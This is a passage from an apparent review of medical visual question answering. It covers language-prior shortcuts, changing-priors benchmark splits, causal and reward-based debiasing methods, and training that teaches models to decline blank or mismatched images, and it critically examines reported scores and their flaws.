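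Ahmed and colleagues limited most replies to 128 tokens, which cut off long answers. GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions without the image and for 38% with it. The researchers therefore counted answers, refusals and empty replies separately, and calculated the gain from seeing the image using only questions with usable replies in both conditions. For GPT-5.5, only 805 of 4,751 questions qualified, and these are unlikely to be typical of the full set.

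Any of these scores should be reported with the chance rate and the distribution of correct answers. For example, 71.9% of RadImageNet-VQA's scans are abnormal, so Qwen2.5-VL-3B's seemingly respectable score of 70.5% is slightly below what a model would get by always giving the majority answer. For multiple-choice questions, reports should include how often each position is correct and how often the correct option is the longest.

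When a model is trained on a benchmark, keeping all the questions about an image in either training or test stops the model from recalling facts about a scan it has already seen. The replacement split of VQA-RAD does this. Ahmed and colleagues went further in their training experiments by grouping questions that had identical wording or shared an image, which they identified by content rather than file name. They sorted 4,746 questions into 3,141 groups and assigned each whole group to training, development or test.

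Grouping questions by wording prevents a model from learning the usual answer to "Is the heart enlarged?" in training and then using it on the same question in the test. The model could still use that answer on a paraphrase unless the questions were also compared by meaning. Grouping by wording would also be impractical for a benchmark such as EndoVis-18-VQA, whose roughly 11,000 questions have only 17 distinct wordings.

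## Training models to depend on the image

Better questions can show whether a model uses the image, but they don't train it to do so. Some researchers have instead changed how models learn or how they turn their scores into an answer. Many test these methods on a changing-priors split, in which the most common answers differ between training and test.

### How SLAKE-CP and VQA-RAD-CP reverse the usual answers

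Some questions in SLAKE usually have the same answer. In *A Causal Approach to Mitigate Modality Preference Bias*, Ye, Naseem and colleagues (2024) counted the answers to "Are there abnormalities in this image?" and found that "yes" outnumbers "no" by 59 to 1 in the training set and by 12 to 0 in the test set. A model that always answers "yes" gets all of these test questions right.

To make a changing-priors version, researchers pool the training and test questions, group them by question type (usually the first words) and answer, and divide the groups unevenly between the new training and test sets. *Cause-Effect Driven Optimization for Robust Medical Visual Question Answering with Language Biases* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives exact ratios. For each question type, 39 of every 40 questions with the most common answer go to training and one goes to the test. The ratio is reversed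 for the second most common answer, and the remaining questions are divided 3 to 1. The table applies these ratios to invented counts.

| Question type | Answer | All questions | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | "no" | 240 | 234 | 6 |
| Yes/no | "yes" | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Which organ | "liver" | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Which organ | "lung" | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| Which organ | other | 40 | 30 | 10 |

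A model that learns only the usual responses answers "no" to the yes/no questions and "liver" to the others. It gets 312 of the 348 training questions right (90%) but only 8 of the 252 test questions (3%).

The recipe also makes the prior much stronger. "No" is correct for 55% of the pooled yes/no questions but for 98% of those in the training set. A low score on such a split therefore shows that a model learns a strong prior when its training data contain one, but not that its score on the ordinary split came from priors.

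At least three procedures have been used to build datasets with these names. Ye and colleagues group questions that have the same wording and answer, keep each group together, and choose training groups that cover the words used in the test. Wan, Teng and colleagues, in *Eliminating Language Bias for Medical Visual Question Answering with Counterfactual Contrastive Training*, move whole groups into the test set of their VQA-RAD-CP until it has 451 questions. The same older model, MEVF+BAN, scores 19.3% on SLAKE-CP in Zhu and colleagues' paper and 29.1% in Wan and colleagues'.

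These recipes divide questions between the training and test sets by wording and answer, not by image. SLAKE's ordinary split keeps each image in only one set, but a SLAKE-CP made this way almost certainly has many images in both, so a model could recognize a test image from training.

### Subtracting the effect of the question

Ye and colleagues' method, MedCFVQA, lets the model learn the priors and removes their effect when it answers. It adapts a method for everyday photographs from *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020). The model has three branches that each score every possible answer, one using only the question, one only the image, and one a combination of the two. A fusion function h merges the three scores.

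1. During training, the model learns to predict the correct answer from the fused score. In Niu and colleagues' version, the question branch and the image branch also learn to predict it separately.
2. At test time, the model computes the fused score for each answer as usual.
3. It computes the score again with the real question but with stand-ins for the image and the combined information. This is the counterfactual score, an estimate of what the model would answer from the question alone.
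4. It subtracts the second score from the first and chooses the answer with the largest difference.

If z_q, z_v and z_k are the scores from the question, the image and the combination, and c is the stand-in value, the final score is

h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

The first part contains the total causal effect of the question and image on the answer, and the second contains the direct causal effect of the question. Niu and colleagues learn c during training, while MedCFVQA uses learned vectors in place of the missing inputs.

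Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Does the picture contain a liver?" when the image has no liver. The calculation below applies one of Niu and colleagues' fusion functions to invented scores. The function adds the three scores, uses a sigmoid to map the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and takes the logarithm. The stand-in value is 0.

| | "yes" | "no" |
|---|---|---|
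| Question branch | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Image and combined branches | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary fused score | −0.20 | −0.47 |
| Score from the question alone | −0.13 | −1.31 |
| Difference | −0.07 | 0.84 |

The ordinary score favors "yes", but the difference favors "no", because the image raised the score of "no" and lowered that of "yes".

The subtraction can also overcorrect. Suppose the image supports both answers equally and adds 0.5 to each, but the difference is 0.05 for "yes" and 0.34 for "no". This happens because the sigmoid flattens out near its top, so the same increase moves a likely answer less than an unlikely one. The method then picks "no", the answer that the question made unlikely.

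MedCFVQA raised accuracy from 85.1% to 89.2% on SLAKE and from 33.7% to 43.0% on SLAKE-CP. Accuracy rose less on VQA-RAD, from 56.3% to 57.4%, and on VQA-RAD-CP, from 73.5% to 75.5%. Without MedCFVQA's correction, the model scored 17 points higher on VQA-RAD-CP than on VQA-RAD, so this version of VQA-RAD-CP is not a harder test.

Ye and colleagues write that MedCFVQA successfully handles SLAKE-CP's questions about plane and position. Compared with the uncorrected model, its accuracy rose from zero to 2.8% on plane questions and from zero to 20.8% on position questions, but fell from 25% to zero on color questions.

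### Other corrections and their scores

Zhan, Peng and colleagues published an earlier method, DeBCF, in 2023, along with the first SLAKE-CP. DeBCF trains the model on altered copies of the questions and images, and also subtracts the effect of the question. DeCoCT, by Wan and colleagues, focuses on clinical terms such as "pleural effusion". It trains the model to give answers that differ from those it would give from the terms alone and resemble those it would give from the image regions that best match the terms.

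Zhu and colleagues' method, CEDO, changes the training process in three ways:

- The image encoder learns faster than the question encoder.
- When the updates that would help the question and the image pull in opposite directions, the method removes the conflicting part.
- Rare answers get more weight.

The weighting formula, as printed, can hardly serve its purpose. In the invented training set above, it would give "no" a weight of 0.6932 and "yes" 0.6936, although "no" is 47 times as common. The paper credits this step with a gain of 2.5 points on SLAKE-CP, so either the code differs from the formula or the gain has another cause.

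*Med-BiasX* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) adds a branch that receives only the question and penalizes the model when that branch is nearly as confident as the full model. A second penalty applies when the branch's predictions come close to the correct answers. The baseline scores in the two papers are identical, so they evidently use the same splits, although *Med-BiasX* calls them SLAKE-BIAS and VQA-RAD-BIAS.

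*Dual Causal Inference* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines two techniques from statistics. The first, backdoor adjustment, averages the model's prediction over a list of common visual patterns and medical terms, weighting each by how common it is overall rather than by how often it occurs with this question and image. The second uses an instrumental variable, a signal that affects the answer only through the model's combined representation of question and image. In medicine or economics, such a signal comes from an outside source, such as a lottery that assigns treatment. Here the model learns both the signal and the hidden bias from the same data, and penalties encourage it to keep the two separate. The data cannot confirm that the learned bias is the real one.

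The table gives overall accuracy in percent, with the score of each method's starting model in brackets where the paper reports it. UpDn is an ordinary VQA model without correction. The DeBCF scores come from Wan and colleagues.

| Method | SLAKE | SLAKE-CP | VQA-RAD | VQA-RAD-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 81.3 | 31.5 | 66.7 | 26.7 |
| CEDO | 83.4 (81.4) | 79.3 (76.4) | 67.4 (65.4) | 92.1 (89.5) |
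| Med-BiasX | 82.5 (81.4) | 78.3 (76.4) | 67.4 (65.4) | 91.5 (89.5) |
| DeBCF | 82.6 | 34.2 | 71.6 | Not reported |
| DeCoCT | 84.9 (83.3) | 49.2 (45.4) | 78.3 (77.0) | 61.9 (57.4) |
| Dual Causal Inference | 88.6 (83.0) | 52.9 | 82.5 (78.3) | Not reported |
| MedCFVQA | 89.2 (85.1) | 43.0 (33.7) | 57.4 (56.3) | 75.5 (73.5) |

CEDO scored 79.3% on SLAKE-CP and Dual Causal Inference scored 52.9%, but the two papers appear to use different splits, so these scores don't show which method is better. Even within Wan and colleagues' comparison, the test sets can't all be the same. DeBCF scored 18.6% on open-ended questions, 35.4% on closed-ended ones and 34.2% overall, which is possible only if about 7% of the questions were open-ended. The corresponding share for DeCoCT is 48%.

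Most of CEDO's and Med-BiasX's advantage over UpDn comes from their starting model, RMLVQA, an earlier correction for everyday photographs. RMLVQA scored 45 points more than UpDn on SLAKE-CP and 63 more on VQA-RAD-CP. On the ordinary splits, RMLVQA and UpDn scored within about a point of each other.

### Beating the split by reversing the answers

If the usual answer in training is nearly always wrong in the test, a model can score well by learning to avoid it. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) raises this problem for VQA-CP, the original changing-priors split. It argues that developers designed almost all published methods to do well on that particular test set, and calls this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

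The medical results look like an example of this. CEDO answered 96.5% of the closed-ended questions in VQA-RAD-CP correctly, but only 73.2% of those in the ordinary VQA-RAD. It would be odd for a model to read images so much better after training on lopsided data. In the invented table, always giving the answer that was rare in training would score 97% on the yes/no questions.

Developers reply that a corrected model must also perform well on the ordinary split, where reversing the usual answers doesn't help. Niu and colleagues' method passed this check, scoring 49.7% on VQA-CP v2 and 63.7% on the ordinary VQA v2, compared with 39.7% and 63.5% for UpDn. One earlier correction scored 52.0% on VQA-CP v2 but only 56.4% on VQA v2. The check can therefore identify a method that raises its changing-priors score by sacrificing ordinary accuracy.

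The medical methods in the table also perform well on the ordinary splits, though gains of one or two points on VQA-RAD's 451 test questions could be due to chance. CEDO scored lower than UpDn on VQA-RAD's closed-ended questions, 73.2% against 76.5%.

But the reply is weaker than it looks, because researchers usually train a new model for each split, as Wan and colleagues say they did. A method could teach the model to reverse a 98% prior on one split and do almost nothing on the other, where the priors are mild. A better check would be to test a single trained model on two sets, one that keeps the usual answers from training and one that reverses them. A model that reads the images should score about the same on both. Reporting balanced accuracy would also help, since a model that always answers "yes" would score only 50% on the invented yes/no questions.

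### Rewarding a changed answer

CORAL, a method from Zafar and colleagues, trains a model with wrong images as well as the right ones. Their earlier tests had found that reinforcement learning made a model's answers less sensitive to the image. CORAL gives the model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one point for a correct answer and an extra half point if its answer changes when a similar image replaces the right one. A model that ignores the image can earn the full point but not the half point.

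A program chooses the substitute by searching for the most similar image whose own question has a different answer. The training data have 5,778 such pairs, from PMC-VQA, PathVQA and SLAKE. As in the team's similar-image test, the original answer may still be correct for the substitute, and the reward then encourages the model to abandon a correct answer. Some pairs have a similarity of 1.00, so the two images may be copies, and a model could earn the half point by giving two different answers to the same picture.

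The team tested CORAL on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks.

| Image | Before training | After CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Right image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
| Gray image | 43.5% | 51.0% |
| Right image, cut up and scrambled | 43.8% | 46.8% |
| No image | 34.5% | 50.8% |

After training, accuracy rose by 6.7 points with the right image (uncertainty range 0.75 to 12.5), by about as much with a gray image, and by 16 points with no image. The gap between the right image and the scrambled one widened from 12.8 to 16.5 points, which may be due to chance. The model also kept its answer on 69.8% of the scrambled images, up from 51.8% before training. The reward was meant to lower that share, and Zafar and colleagues call the result unfavorable.

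They emphasize that the share of questions the model answered incorrectly with the right image but correctly with the scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. This is an improvement, since the right image misled the model less often. However, a model that never changed its answer would score zero on this measure, so a low score doesn't show that a model depends on the image.

Three of the four benchmarks also supplied training data. Accuracy rose most on PMC-VQA, by 15 points, and fell by 5 points on PathVQA. It rose by 6 points on VQA-RAD, which was not used in training, but that gain could be due to chance.

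### Teaching a model to decline

TIDE, the training method that Ahmed and colleagues built on their two propositions, teaches a model to decline when the image is blank or wrong. It has two stages. The first trains only the layer that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that the question's representation becomes more similar to that of the right image than to those of four wrong ones. The second trains the language model on four versions of every question:

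- With the right image, the model should give the correct answer.
- With a blank image, it should reply that it can't answer because the image is blank.
- With a wrong image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray, it should reply that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
- With an image from a different field, it should give the same reply.

The training set had 3,000 questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology, documents and video frames, and the test set had another 1,000. The 15 training runs covered ten open-weight models, some of them more than once with different random starting points. A judge model checked whether each reply treated a blank or wrong image as if it supported the question. Before this training, the models did so for 45.0% to 88.2% of these images, and afterwards for 2.9% to 18.1%. Both ranges are probably too high, because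 the judge flagged more replies than human reviewers did.

The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, show where the method works and what it costs.

| Measure | Before | After TIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Answered despite a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Answered despite an image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Answered despite a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Failed to answer with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

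The last figure varied from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and the runs with the most refusals on invalid images also had the most on valid ones. In one run with another model, InternVL3-8B, the figure reached 44.3%, and accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

Ablation tests show that training on wrong images accounts for most of the method's effect. Ordinary fine-tuning on the right images alone raised the share of invalid images that Qwen2.5-VL-7B treated as valid from 44.7% to 96.4%. Adding only blank images to the training fixed the problem for blank images, but the model still answered on 91.6% of the wrong images, whether they came from the same field or another. Training it to decline questions that a valid image couldn't answer did not teach it to decline when the image was invalid.

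The first stage is harder to justify. Without a filter to reject mismatched images, it made the problem worse in 14 of the 15 runs, as measured by a judge that saw only the text of the replies. The theorem behind this stage also concerns a different loss from the one the team used.

TIDE does not make a model better at reading valid images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on them was 47.0% before training and between 45.7% and 52.6% afterwards. A separate filter that rejects images that don't match the question reduced this model's unsupported answers about as much as TIDE did, but the filter can only discard answers. With the right images, the TIDE model answered 45.4% of the questions correctly, while the original model with the filter answered 38.4% correctly.

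In medicine, telling a model to decline a wrong image from the same field is questionable. "Is the heart enlarged?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, and the model cannot tell from the picture that it belongs to another patient. The best reply would describe the heart in the new X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues checked for wrong images that could still support the question and flagged only 2 of 3,000, but their human reviewers disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to images of this kind. The remaining unsupported answers were most common for chest X-rays.

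### When training without images works better

Zafar and colleagues tested two reinforcement-learning versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025). One was trained on 16,512 text-only medical exam questions, and the other on 115,456 PMC-VQA questions with images. Each model got a reward of +1 for a correct answer in the required format and −1 otherwise. Huang and colleagues had removed questions that a small version of the model always got wrong or usually got right.

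They expected images to help, but the text-only version had the higher average over six image benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No medical training | Trained on text only | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | 49.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% |
| MMMU, health and medicine | 52.9% | 56.9% | 55.3% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 18.9% | 24.4% | 24.1% |
| PathVQA | 65.4% | 66.8% | 57.1% |
| SLAKE | 65.7% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
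| VQA-RAD | 68.8% | 64.7% | 63.5% |
| Average | 53.5% | 54.9% | 53.7% |

The text-only version's lead of 1.2 points depends on PathVQA. Without that benchmark, the version trained with images is ahead, at 53.0% against 52.5%. If PMC-VQA is also excluded, because the version trained with images had trained on the same kind of question, the text-only version leads by about half a point. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model shows the same pattern. Apart from PathVQA, the two kinds of training worked about equally well.

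Training on images may have hurt performance on PathVQA because PMC-VQA's questions have four options, while half of PathVQA's are yes/no. Huang and colleagues blame the quality of PMC-VQA's machine-written questions. The comparison can't separate these two explanations. The amount of training also differed, with five passes through the text questions and one through the image questions.

Even with seven times as many questions, training with images still brought no clear advantage over text-only training on tests of image reading. This is partly because these benchmarks also reward medical knowledge and practice with exam questions. Scores on MedXpertQA-MM, which has long patient histories, rose by more than 5 points after either kind of training. A doctor who studied only textbooks would also do better on it, so a gain from text-only training does not necessarily come from a shortcut.

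In Zafar and colleagues' tests on 400 questions, the model trained only on text did no better than the untrained model when both had the right images. Without any images, it scored 47.0%, about 12 points more than the untrained model.

### Larger models and other untested cases

No published study has tested any of these methods on the leading commercial models. The causal methods apply to models trained on one small dataset, and most of those models choose from a fixed list of answers. A large VLM gets its priors from outside that dataset, so a high score for CEDO on SLAKE-CP is little evidence of whether a similar correction would help a large VLM.

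Ahmed and colleagues also tried TIDE on larger versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Before training, the versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters answered on 45.0%, 38.6% and 28.1% of invalid images. TIDE lowered the rate to 10.5% for the 32-billion version and 10.1% for the 72-billion version. If larger models keep answering on fewer invalid images, the training may help them less, while refusals of valid images could still be a serious problem. Only the companies that own the leading models can run this training on them.

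It is also unclear whether learning to depend on the image makes a model better at reading scans. No one has run these models through Lotfinia and colleagues' swap test or compared them with radiologists on the same cases. TIDE's gains carried over to MMStar, a general benchmark it had not trained on, where unsupported answers fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed. But on HallusionBench, which tests whether answers follow from the image, the TIDE model scored 56.7% and the original model 56.2%, a difference well within the margin of error.
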